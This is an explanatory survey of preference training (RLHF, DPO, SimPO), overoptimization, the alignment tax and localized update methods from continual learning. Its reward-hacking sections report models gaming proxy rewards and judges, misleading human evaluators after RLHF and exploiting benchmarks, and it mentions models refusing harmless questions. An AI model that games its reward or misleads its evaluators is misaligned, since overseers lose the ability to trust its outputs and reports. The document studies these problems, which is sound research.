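# Does limiting where training acts on a language model reduce reward hacking and the alignment tax?

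## Proxy rewards, overoptimization and the alignment tax

Developers first train a large language model, which is a neural network, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text. They then train it to give responses that follow instructions, avoid harm and suit the people who read them. This later stage needs a score that rates responses, and the score usually only approximates what the developers want. Training on the score can teach the model to exploit its errors, which researchers call reward hacking. It can also damage abilities the model already had, a loss researchers call the alignment tax.

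In ordinary training, any token in the training data can change any of the network's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output). A localized update limits the change to some of the parameters, some directions in the space of all parameters, or some of the tokens. Researchers hope that a model changed in fewer places will keep more of its existing abilities and exploit flaws in the reward less. To judge whether this works, we need to know what preference training optimizes and how researchers measure each kind of damage.

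### Training on preferences

The policy is the model being trained, and π(y|x) is the probability that it gives response y to prompt x. The reference model, π_ref, is the same model before the training stage in question. The true reward is how good a response is by the standard the developers care about. Nobody can measure it for every response, so training uses a measurable substitute, the proxy reward.

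The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes three steps: supervised fine-tuning on good example responses, training a reward model, and reinforcement learning against that reward model.

The reward model learns from preference pairs. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, which gives a winner y_w and a loser y_l. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, links these choices to a numerical reward r:

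P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95% of the time. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so the reward has no natural zero. Developers fit the reward model by minimizing −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), averaged over the pairs.

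The policy then trains to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average proxy reward of the policy's responses. The second, weighted by β, penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that this penalty keeps the policy near the kind of responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

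The KL divergence in the penalty measures how far the policy's probability distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's. It is the average of log(policy probability / reference probability) over all possible responses, weighted by the policy's probabilities. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

KL divergence measures how much a policy's output distribution has moved from the reference model's, but not whether the outputs have improved. Suppose a factual question has three possible responses: a short correct answer, a correct answer padded with repetition, and a fluent wrong answer. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. After training, the policy gives them 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The KL divergence is 0.3 × log(0.3/0.6) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.2) = −0.208 + 0.458 + 0 = 0.25 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.23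 nats, so KL divergence is not symmetric and therefore not a true distance. A second policy, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, also has a KL divergence of 0.25 nats from the reference model, but it answers correctly only 50% of the time, compared with 80% for the first policy.

To optimize the objective, reinforcement learning samples responses from the policy, scores them with the reward model, and updates the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a method now in wide use. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and rates each answer by its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. It applies that rating to every token of the answer and adds the KL penalty directly to the loss.

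*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) counts AI judges and programmatic checkers, such as unit tests for code, as proxy rewards alongside models of human preferences. An AI judge passes on its own biases. A checker that looks only at the final answer gives full reward to a correct guess, even when the reasoning is invented.

### DPO and SimPO: losses without a reward model

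The penalized objective has an exact solution, which multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. In the three-response example, suppose the proxy reward is 1 for the padded answer and 0 for the others. With β = 1, the padded answer's probability rises from 20% to 40%. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.25, it rises to 93%.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) runs this solution backwards. If the best policy follows from the reward, the reward also follows from the policy: it equals β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two responses to the same prompt, that extra term cancels. Rafailov and colleagues put the remainder into the Bradley-Terry model and obtained a loss that trains the policy directly on preference pairs:

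L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))]

Here E is the average over the preference data, x the prompt, y_w and y_l the winning and losing responses, σ the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Each log-ratio measures how much more probable a response has become since training began. Minimizing the loss raises the winner's log-ratio relative to the loser's, and this effect is strongest for pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. DPO still has a proxy reward, implied by the log-ratios, although it has no separate reward model.

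SimPO drops the reference model as well. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, observed that DPO's implied reward does not match what governs generation, which is roughly the average log-probability of a response's tokens. After DPO training, only about half of their training pairs had a winner with a higher average log-probability than the loser. They used that average as the reward:

L_SimPO = −E[log σ((β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ)]

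|y_w| and |y_l| are the lengths of the two responses in tokens, and γ is a margin by which the winner should lead. β is now only a scaling constant (values of 2.0 to 2.5 worked well) and no longer puts a price on KL divergence. Dividing by length matters, because without it the policy drifted toward longer and worse responses.

SimPO's loss has no term that keeps the policy close to its starting point. Meng and colleagues still measured low KL divergence, which they attributed to a small learning rate, varied preference data and the general robustness of large models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that without such a term a model has more freedom to collapse or drift, and that aggressive SimPO training can be less stable than DPO.

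### Reward hacking is wider than overoptimization

Reward hacking means earning a high proxy reward through behaviour the developers did not intend. Overoptimization is a narrower term for the stage of training when the proxy reward still rises but the true reward falls. Many papers equate the two, and Wang and colleagues list "reward overoptimization" among the synonyms and close relatives of reward hacking.

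Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if some change of policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true one. In their example, a robot should clean three equally important rooms, but its reward counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two. If the reward counts both the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is still incomplete but is not hackable. The paper also proves that when every randomized policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only in trivial cases, such as a reward that never varies. Useful unhackable proxies become possible once the set of policies is restricted, which is one theoretical reason to study limiting what training can reach.

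*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines hacking relative to a base policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy makes the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. In the paper's traffic example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes under typical human driving, and a policy hacks that proxy if optimizing it makes commutes longer than they are with human drivers.

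Both definitions miss cases that matter in practice. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that an exploit can be present from the start, or can raise the proxy without changing the quality of the work. In his example, an AI judge scored the explanations given by a defect-detection system. A revised prompt included vocabulary the judge favoured, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

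That case changed only a prompt, not the model's weights, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found much the same pattern in ordinary RLHF in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The programming reward checked only the two simplest unit tests for each problem, to imitate what a hurried human would check. People then judged the outputs, with 3 to 10 minutes for each. After RLHF, their approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in two question-answering set-ups and by 14.3 points in programming, but correctness barely increased and they accepted wrong outputs more often. Because the true reward did not collapse, someone looking only for overoptimization would have missed the problem.

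*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, distinguishes between exploiting a learned reward, exploiting visible tests, tampering with the test environment, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. It cites a tool-use benchmark in which DeepSeek-V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a sibling model tuned with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. This comparison fits the view that reinforcement learning amplifies exploits that already occur at a low rate, though one pair of models is weak evidence for a general rule.

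One way to track this is the proxy gap, the average proxy reward minus the average true reward. Wahi suggests subtracting the gap measured before training to isolate what training added. The gap is meaningful only if both rewards use the same scale. A proxy that differs from the true reward by the same constant on every response has a gap but still ranks the responses correctly.

### The overoptimization curve

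Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurements of overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring true reward requires a very large number of human judgments, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against the proxies and measured how the gold score changed.

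The study optimized against the proxy reward using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the policy's weights. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell, producing the hump-shaped curve that later work often cites.

The curves followed simple formulas in d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one:

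Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score. α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly the exploitation of errors reduces it. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, the peak comes at a quarter of the KL divergence at which the gain reaches zero. The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) and then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

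Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, and more preference data also helped. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, despite their difference in size. The KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score, so its effect resembled stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result may depend on the training settings.

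Their other warning, that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across different methods, matters more for localized updates. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same amount of optimization, and of overoptimization. Some changes to a policy add KL divergence without affecting either reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially and add little KL divergence. Localized and ordinary updates are different methods of optimization, so a lower final KL divergence is not by itself evidence that a localized update exploits the proxy less. This matters for any claim that localized updates save part of the KL budget (the KL divergence a run uses or is allowed to use).

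The experiment scored outputs with a gold model, so it could not capture errors in the human judgments behind that model. It also did not show whether the hump occurs without a separately trained reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that it does in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same log-ratios. Instead of a gold score, they used the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones.

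The hump appeared with all three losses. Runs with a large KL budget often performed best after only a quarter of the data, then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model got worse almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The 2022 reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about as well, so the exact shape deserves little weight.

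Part of the cause is that preference data only weakly constrain the policy. For example, with three possible responses, two annotators might disagree about which of the first two is better, while nobody has rated the third. A policy that splits its probability evenly between the first two minimizes the DPO loss, but so does a policy that always gives the third.

Two further results from the 2024 experiments suggest that a smaller change is not necessarily safer. A length penalty altered the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not remove the overoptimization, and may have made it worse. Response length also explained more of the policy's implied reward under tighter KL budgets. The researchers hypothesize that a policy with little room to change relies on the simplest features available.

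### The alignment tax and forgetting

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the alignment tax as the model's score on a general evaluation suite before alignment minus its score afterwards, so a positive number is a loss. The suite tests skills that alignment training was not meant to change. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025), for instance, used MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Conventional training on AI feedback lowered the scores in most of the paper's comparisons.

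The alignment tax varies with the training objective, model size and the reward reached. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) reports that the InstructGPT work identified the tax and substantially reduced it by mixing the original text-prediction objective into the reinforcement learning. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports severe taxes in small models but "alignment bonuses" at 13 and 52 billion parameters, where the trained models did better on tests without worked examples and equally well on tests with a few. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), the tax grew as the reward grew.

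The alignment tax closely resembles catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of earlier abilities when a network learns something new. The term comes from research on continual learning, which trains one network on a sequence of tasks. Alignment is also a later stage of training on new data, and the same parameters serve both the old skills and the new behaviour. Each training step moves the parameters against the gradient of the new loss, the direction in which that loss rises fastest. If this gradient partly opposes the gradient of the loss on an old skill, the step that improves the new behaviour makes the old skill worse. Gradient projection, one form of localized update, removes the part of the step that lies along protected directions.

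This kind of forgetting is probably only part of the alignment tax. Sun and colleagues name other possible causes, including poorly chosen data, a badly specified objective, optimizer settings and miscalibrated refusals. A model that refuses harmless questions will score lower on general benchmarks even if it still knows the answers, and protecting old parameters may not fix that.

The alignment tax and reward hacking can also occur separately. Training on a perfect reward could still damage a model's ability to do arithmetic, and a model could learn to flatter its judge without losing that ability. Whether confining an update preserves the model's earlier abilities is therefore a separate question from whether it reduces exploitation of the proxy reward.

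## Where an update can be limited

An ordinary training step is θ ← θ − ηg, where θ stands for all the parameters, g is the gradient of the loss and η is the learning rate. Developers can restrict this step in at least six ways, and "localized" could describe any of them. Restricting it in one way often doesn't restrict it in the others. For example, training on 10% of the tokens can still change every parameter, and changing 1% of the parameters can still alter the response to every prompt.

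### Limits on parameters and directions

A parameter mask m holds a 1 for each parameter that may change and a 0 for each that may not. The step becomes θ ← θ − η(m ⊙ g), where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A mask can pick out single weights or whole layers. It determines which parameters can change but not by how much. The frozen weights keep their values, but their contribution to the output may change because the trained layers before them produce different inputs.

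A cap on rank works differently. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices, and the rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its rows. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze each original matrix W₀ and added a trainable product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + ΔW = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k, so the change ΔW has rank at most r. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries, but at r = 8 the two factors have only 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) reports that adapters often amount to 1–2% of a whole model's parameters.

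Hu and colleagues wanted to reduce the computing resources that fine-tuning needs, not to protect old abilities. A low-rank change usually affects many weights. If B is the column (1, 2) and A is the row (3, 4), then BA has the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8), so all four entries change although the rank is only 1. Adding 1 to each of the two diagonal entries changes only half the matrix but has rank 2. Limiting the rank also doesn't limit the size of the change.

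Gradient projection restricts directions in the space of all parameters. In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019), the researchers trained a network on one task and then stored, for a sample of its examples, the gradient of the network's output. A small step at right angles to that gradient leaves the output almost unchanged. When training on a new task, they removed the stored directions from each new gradient:

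g̃ = g − Σᵢ (⟨g, vᵢ⟩ / ⟨vᵢ, vᵢ⟩) vᵢ

The vᵢ are the stored gradients, made perpendicular to one another, and ⟨g, vᵢ⟩ is the dot product. A small step against g̃ still lowers the new loss unless g lies entirely within the protected directions, in which case g̃ is zero. OGPSA applies the same idea to safety training.

Farajtabar and colleagues trained a small network on five versions of a digit-recognition task in turn. Afterward, the network had 79.5% accuracy on the first version, compared with 60.6% after ordinary training. This protection against forgetting holds only near the parameter values at which they computed the stored gradients, and large learning rates weakened it. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) notes that memory use grows with the number of stored gradients times the number of parameters. The digit experiments used 200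 gradients, which would mean storing 1.4 trillion numbers for a 7-billion-parameter language model.

*PLATE* (Cosentino, 2026) combines several of these limits. Its update is ΔW = BAQᵀ, where a fixed B selects the neurons that may change, a fixed Q selects the input directions the update can act on, and only the small matrix A is trained. Cosentino proves that the model's outputs on the old data stay exactly the same if ΔW·h = 0 for every internal signal h that those data send into a layer. Developers rarely have the original training data, so PLATE estimates the directions to protect from the weights themselves, which makes its protection approximate. Some permitted update will then still increase the loss on the old data, by an amount that grows with the square of the size of ΔW·h. This is a worst case, and a typical update may do less harm.

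### Limits on tokens, examples and outputs

Token selection changes the loss instead of the parameters. DPO's implied reward for a response is a sum with one term per token:

r̂ₜ = β log(π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎))

Here yₜ is the token at position t, and y₍<ₜ₎ are the tokens before it. A token-weighted version of DPO uses Σ cₜr̂ₜ, and ordinary DPO sets every cₜ to 1. If each cₜ is 0 or 1, the weights form a mask. ConfPO uses such a mask to train only on tokens to which the policy gives low probability.

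Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) show in *Se-DPO* that weighting a token by cₜ is approximately the same as giving its position its own KL penalty, βₜ = β/cₜ. Doubling a token's weight halves its penalty, which lets the policy move further from the reference model at that position. A token with a weight of 0 drops out of the loss, but its probability can still move when training on other tokens changes shared parameters, even though the formula implies an infinite penalty that would hold it in place.

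Token masks also require a way to find the tokens that matter. Existing methods identify them using teacher models, pairs of contrasting models, learned masks or the policy's own probabilities. The tokens that matter may also change during training. When Zhao and colleagues updated the token weights during training, only 33.6% of the tokens in the top fifth early in the run were still there at the end.

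Gradient routing (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, *Gradient Routing*, 2024) makes the parameter mask depend on the example, so a developer can specify which region of the network each kind of data may update. The masks block gradients only during the backward pass, so the whole network still computes the output. In one experiment, the researchers trained a 303-million-parameter model and routed the token "California" to a single dimension of its internal signal. The same dimension also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although nobody had routed those tokens. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. It helps when a developer can label only some of the unwanted data, but it also means the labels do not fully determine what ends up in the region.

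A KL penalty limits only how far the model's outputs drift, so every token can still contribute to the update and every parameter can still change. The drift is measured on the training prompts, so the penalty can miss changes in how the model responds to other kinds of prompt.

### Sparsity that nobody imposed

Training can leave most of a model's parameters unchanged even without a parameter mask. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning or preference training that could change every parameter. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the parameters were effectively unchanged, compared with only 6–15% after supervised fine-tuning. The changed weights lay in nearly every matrix, and the changes had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. A LoRA update, by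 contrast, has low rank and leaves few entries untouched. KL penalties had little effect on the sparsity, and a SimPO model trained without one still had 86.5% of its parameters unchanged.

Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Models usually run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that cannot register a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of parameters received a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% showed no change in BF16 afterwards. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 to register, and a typical step in their reinforcement learning runs was about 0.000003, so this would take roughly 26 steps in the same direction. The training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which these small steps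 add up, so the weights that looked unchanged in BF16 were not protected from training.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the rounding explanation by raising the learning rate, and most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. But they think rounding is only part of the cause. Five runs from the same starting model, with different data and algorithms, changed the same weights more often than chance would predict. The researchers attribute this to the pretrained model's structure, which steers reinforcement learning toward some weights and away from others.

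Deliberately restricting training to a subset of weights, called a mask, has given mixed results. Mukherjee and colleagues recorded which weights a full DPO run had changed, then repeated the run with all the others frozen. The new model matched the first on 94.0% of its weights and scored at least as well on every test. However, they needed the full run to find the mask, and a nearly identical model will presumably exploit its reward in much the same way. Zhu and colleagues restricted training to the "principal" weights, which contribute most to a matrix's strongest directions, and performance fell markedly. Training small weights outside that group came close to matching the full run.

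### Two contexts that share a weight

Different contexts use the same parameters, so freezing some parameters does not confine the effects of training to particular contexts. A model with two weights can show this. Let the probability of a wanted token be σ(w·x), where w is the vector of weights and x is the vector of context features. Context A has features (1, 1) and context B has features (1, 0), so both contexts use the first weight but only A uses the second. The weights start at (0, 0), which gives the token a probability of 0.50 in both contexts.

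The model now trains on context A alone, with the loss −log σ(w·x). The gradient of this loss is −(1 − 0.50) × (1, 1) = (−0.5, −0.5), so one step with a learning rate of 1 adds 0.5 to each weight that is allowed to change.

| Weights trained | Weights after the step | Probability in A | Probability in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| First only | (0.5, 0) | 0.62 | 0.62 |
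| Second only | (0, 0.5) | 0.62 | 0.50 |

Training only the first weight moves B exactly as much as ordinary training does, while training only the second doesn't move B at all. Both freeze half the parameters, so the difference comes from which half is frozen. Gradient projection also produces the last row, because B's output depends only on the direction (1, 0), and removing that direction from the update leaves (0, 0.5).

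Protecting B reduced the gain on A, which reached 0.62 instead of 0.73. Here a step twice as long would make up the difference without affecting B. If A's features had also been (1, 0), projection would have removed the whole update and A could not have improved. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) makes a similar point about real networks, where projection leaves less room for each new task and works least well when the inputs of different tasks overlap. Projection also blocks changes that would have helped the old task, so if the wanted token was also the right answer in B, protecting B kept B from improving.

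The other limits do not reliably protect B either. The example already includes the equivalent of a token mask, because B was never part of the loss, yet B still moved in two of the three cases. A rank cap of 1 would have no effect, because the two weights form a single row and any change to them has rank at most 1. A KL penalty measured only in context A would be the same for both masks, since both produce a drift of 0.03 nats there.

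Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyse this kind of spillover in language models. For a small step on prompt x with response y, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives their formula for the change at another prompt x′ as

Δ log π(· | x′) ≈ −η 𝒜(x′) 𝒦(x′, x) 𝒢(x, y)

𝒢 is the push that the loss gives to the model's raw scores at x. 𝒦 measures how much the two prompts rely on the same parameters, by multiplying their gradients. 𝒜 converts the resulting change in scores at x′ into a change in log-probabilities. In the two-weight example, 𝒦 is (1 × 1) + (1 × 0) = 1, with one term for each weight. Freezing a weight removes its term, so freezing the first weight removes the whole overlap. Freezing the second weight has no effect on B because its term is already 0.

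In a large model, a tighter limit can make a behaviour spread further. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B on code with hidden security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to code. The share of coherent but misaligned answers fell from 10.4% with LoRA at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64, and was about 0.3% with full fine-tuning. They suggest that a low-rank update has too little room to learn the narrow coding habit separately, so it strengthens a general tendency toward bad behaviour that the model already has.

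The experiment shows that a smaller set of possible updates can produce a broader change in behaviour, but it does not establish a rule about low rank. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters did not show the peak at rank 1, and some of the measurements came from a single training run. Full fine-tuning on openly harmful medical advice did spread misalignment, to about 22% of answers.

### What each limit controls

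| Limit | What it controls directly | What it leaves free | What the developer must know in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter mask | Which weights may change | The size of the change, and its effect on every context that uses those weights | Which weights the new behaviour needs and which the old abilities depend on |
| Rank cap (LoRA) | The number of independent directions in each matrix's change | Which directions those are, how large the change is, and which outputs it affects | The rank, and which matrices to adapt |
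| Gradient projection | Movement along protected directions | All other directions, and the effects of steps too large for the approximation | Examples of the abilities to protect, or an estimate of their directions |
| Token mask or weights | How much each token contributes to the loss | Which parameters change, and the probabilities of tokens outside the loss | Which tokens matter to the preference, possibly at each stage of training |
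| Gradient routing | Which parameters each example may change | What else the chosen region absorbs, and how the regions work together | Labels for at least some examples, and a region for each label |
| KL penalty | Average output drift on the training prompts | Which parameters change, whether the drift is good or bad, and behaviour on other prompts | A reference model, suitable prompts and the strength of the penalty |

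## Selective plasticity in continual learning

In continual learning, a network that can change all its weights learns each new task well but often overwrites what it learned from previous ones. Freezing every weight would prevent this forgetting, but the network would also learn nothing new. This trade-off is called the stability-plasticity problem. Selective plasticity is one response, in which some parts of the network can change and the rest are protected.

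*Same Methods, Different Rankings* (Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu, 2026) writes the general objective as the new task's loss plus λ times a term that preserves old knowledge. It measures forgetting as the best accuracy a network reached on an old task minus its accuracy at the end of the sequence. The preservation term can be a soft penalty, or a method can forbid some changes outright. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) notes that both approaches have reduced forgetting considerably, but without formal guarantees.

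### Elastic weight consolidation

James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in 2017. After training on the old task, which gives parameters θ*, they estimated how much each parameter matters to that task. They then trained on the new task with the loss

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each parameter back toward its old value. The stiffness of the spring is Fᵢ, a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix:

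Fᵢ = E[(∂ log p(y|x, θ) / ∂θᵢ)²], evaluated at θ*

The average runs over old-task inputs x and outputs y drawn from the model's own predictions. Fᵢ estimates how sensitive those predictions are to parameter i. If the parameter changes are small and interactions between parameters are ignored, half the sum of Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)² approximates the KL divergence between the old and new predictions on the old inputs. EWC therefore resembles the KL penalty in RLHF, but it estimates drift on the old task's data rather than on the new training prompts.

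The two-weight model from the previous section illustrates the penalty if context B is the old task and context A is the new one. B's output depends only on the first weight, so that weight has a Fisher value of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the second has a value of 0. Neither weight has moved before the first step, so the penalty is zero and both weights go to 0.5, as in ordinary training. In the second step, with λ = 4, the penalty pulls the first weight back to 0.27, while the second weight continues to 0.77. The probability in B, which had risen from 0.50 to 0.62, falls to 0.57.

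EWC discourages harmful changes but does not rule them out. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) points out that a strong enough reward can override the penalty. EWC also loses information by using only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. For example, if an old task depends only on the sum of two weights, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount would do no harm, but EWC penalizes both changes.

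EWC stores two extra numbers per parameter, the old value and the Fisher value, which comes to 14 billion numbers for a 7-billion-parameter model. It also needs old-task data once, to estimate the Fisher values. Iordache and colleagues used 200 examples.

Later methods kept a penalty but changed what it measures. Synaptic Intelligence and Memory Aware Synapses estimate each parameter's importance differently. *InTAct* (2025) limits drift in the network's internal signals instead of its weights, and outperformed both methods and EWC on three image benchmarks. For reinforcement learning, *RL Forgets!* (2026) replaces a limit on KL divergence from earlier policies, which would be impractical to compute, with a penalty that keeps parameter movement sparse. The method stores no old data, and on Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, it reduced forgetting by 13.7% and improved pretrained abilities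 by 7.0%. Forgetting is therefore still a problem in reinforcement learning, although *RL's Razor* (2025) found it milder than in supervised fine-tuning.

### Masks that freeze old parameters

Parameter isolation freezes old weights instead of pulling them back toward their previous values. Progressive networks freeze all the old parameters and add new ones for each task. Piggyback freezes a pretrained network and learns a mask for each task that switches some of the weights off. Since the underlying weights never change, the network can't forget a task as long as it uses the right mask. But Piggyback has to store a mask for every task, at one bit per weight, and it needs a task label for each input, which chatbot prompts don't have.

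Zhang, Janson and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming Generic Knowledge Loss with Selective Parameter Update*, avoided the need for labels by updating a single shared network. They worked with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. They considered only the first layer of each feed-forward block for training, and these layers together hold about a third of the parameters. They averaged the gradient of the new task's loss over a sample of examples, then trained the 10% of eligible weights with the largest average gradients, or about 3% of the whole model. They also stored and replayed some examples from earlier tasks in the sequence, up to about 4% of each dataset.

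Across six image datasets, accuracy on the new tasks rose by an average of 21.3 percentage points. Accuracy on ImageNet, a broad image collection used to test pretrained knowledge, fell by 0.9 points. Full fine-tuning with replay gained 18.5 points on the new tasks and lost 17.6 on ImageNet.

The number of trained weights explains little of the loss on ImageNet. Training the top 1% of eligible weights lowered the ImageNet score by 1.1 points, and training the top 50% lowered it by 0.95. Training a random selection lowered it by only 0.04 points but produced a smaller gain on the new tasks, 17.7 points. The weights most useful for a new task also seem to be somewhat more important to old knowledge, so training them causes slightly more forgetting.

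Replay limited forgetting among the new tasks, while the mask protected performance on ImageNet. When Zhang and colleagues cut the examples stored for replay from 4% to 1% of each dataset, forgetting among the new tasks rose from 4.5 to 10.3 points, but the drop on ImageNet stayed at about 1 point.

### Projecting gradients away from old tasks

Orthogonal gradient descent, described in the previous section, removes every component of an update that lies along a protected direction, even one that would help the old task. Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), which David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato introduced in 2017, removes only what does harm. It works as follows:

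1. Store some examples of each old task. Iordache and colleagues kept 200 per task.
2. At each training step, compute the new task's gradient g and, for each old task k, the gradient gₖ of the loss on its stored examples.
3. If ⟨g, gₖ⟩ ≥ 0 for every old task, apply the ordinary update. A small step against g then raises none of the old losses.
4. Otherwise, replace g with the closest vector that meets this condition for every old task.

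With a single old task, the replacement in step 4 is

g̃ = g − (⟨g, gₖ⟩ / ⟨gₖ, gₖ⟩) gₖ

In the two-weight model, the new gradient is (−0.5, −0.5). If the wanted token is also the right answer in context B, the old gradient is (−0.5, 0). The dot product is 0.25, so GEM allows the full update and B also improves. If the token is wrong in B, the old gradient is (0.5, 0) and the dot product is −0.25. GEM then changes the new gradient to (0, −0.5), so the update leaves B unchanged. GEM has to compute an extra gradient for every old task at every step. A later variant, A-GEM, saves time by using one gradient averaged over the old tasks.

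Gradient Projection Memory (GPM), which Gobinda Saha, Isha Garg and Kaushik Roy published in 2021, stores directions instead of examples. It relies on a fact about matrix layers: each row of the gradient G is a weighted sum of the inputs h that the layer received. After learning a task, GPM passes some of its examples through the network, collects the inputs to each layer, and uses a singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of their size. These directions become the columns of a matrix M. During later training, the update for the layer is

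G̃ = G − GMMᵀ

Any input from an earlier task that lies in the span of the stored directions then gives G̃h = 0, so the update doesn't change how the layer responds to it. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, storing 1,000 directions takes about 4.1 million numbers. The layer has only 4,096 independent input directions, and later tasks can't update the weights along the ones GPM protects.

### PLATE: protection without old data

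GEM and GPM need examples of the old tasks, at least while they build their memories, whereas PLATE, introduced in the previous section, needs only the model's weights.

In each weight matrix, the method lets only redundant neurons change, meaning those whose weights point in nearly the same direction as those of many others. It limits the changes to the input directions to which the remaining, frozen neurons respond least. The reasoning is that pretraining tunes neurons to common inputs, so a direction that few neurons respond to is probably rare in old inputs.

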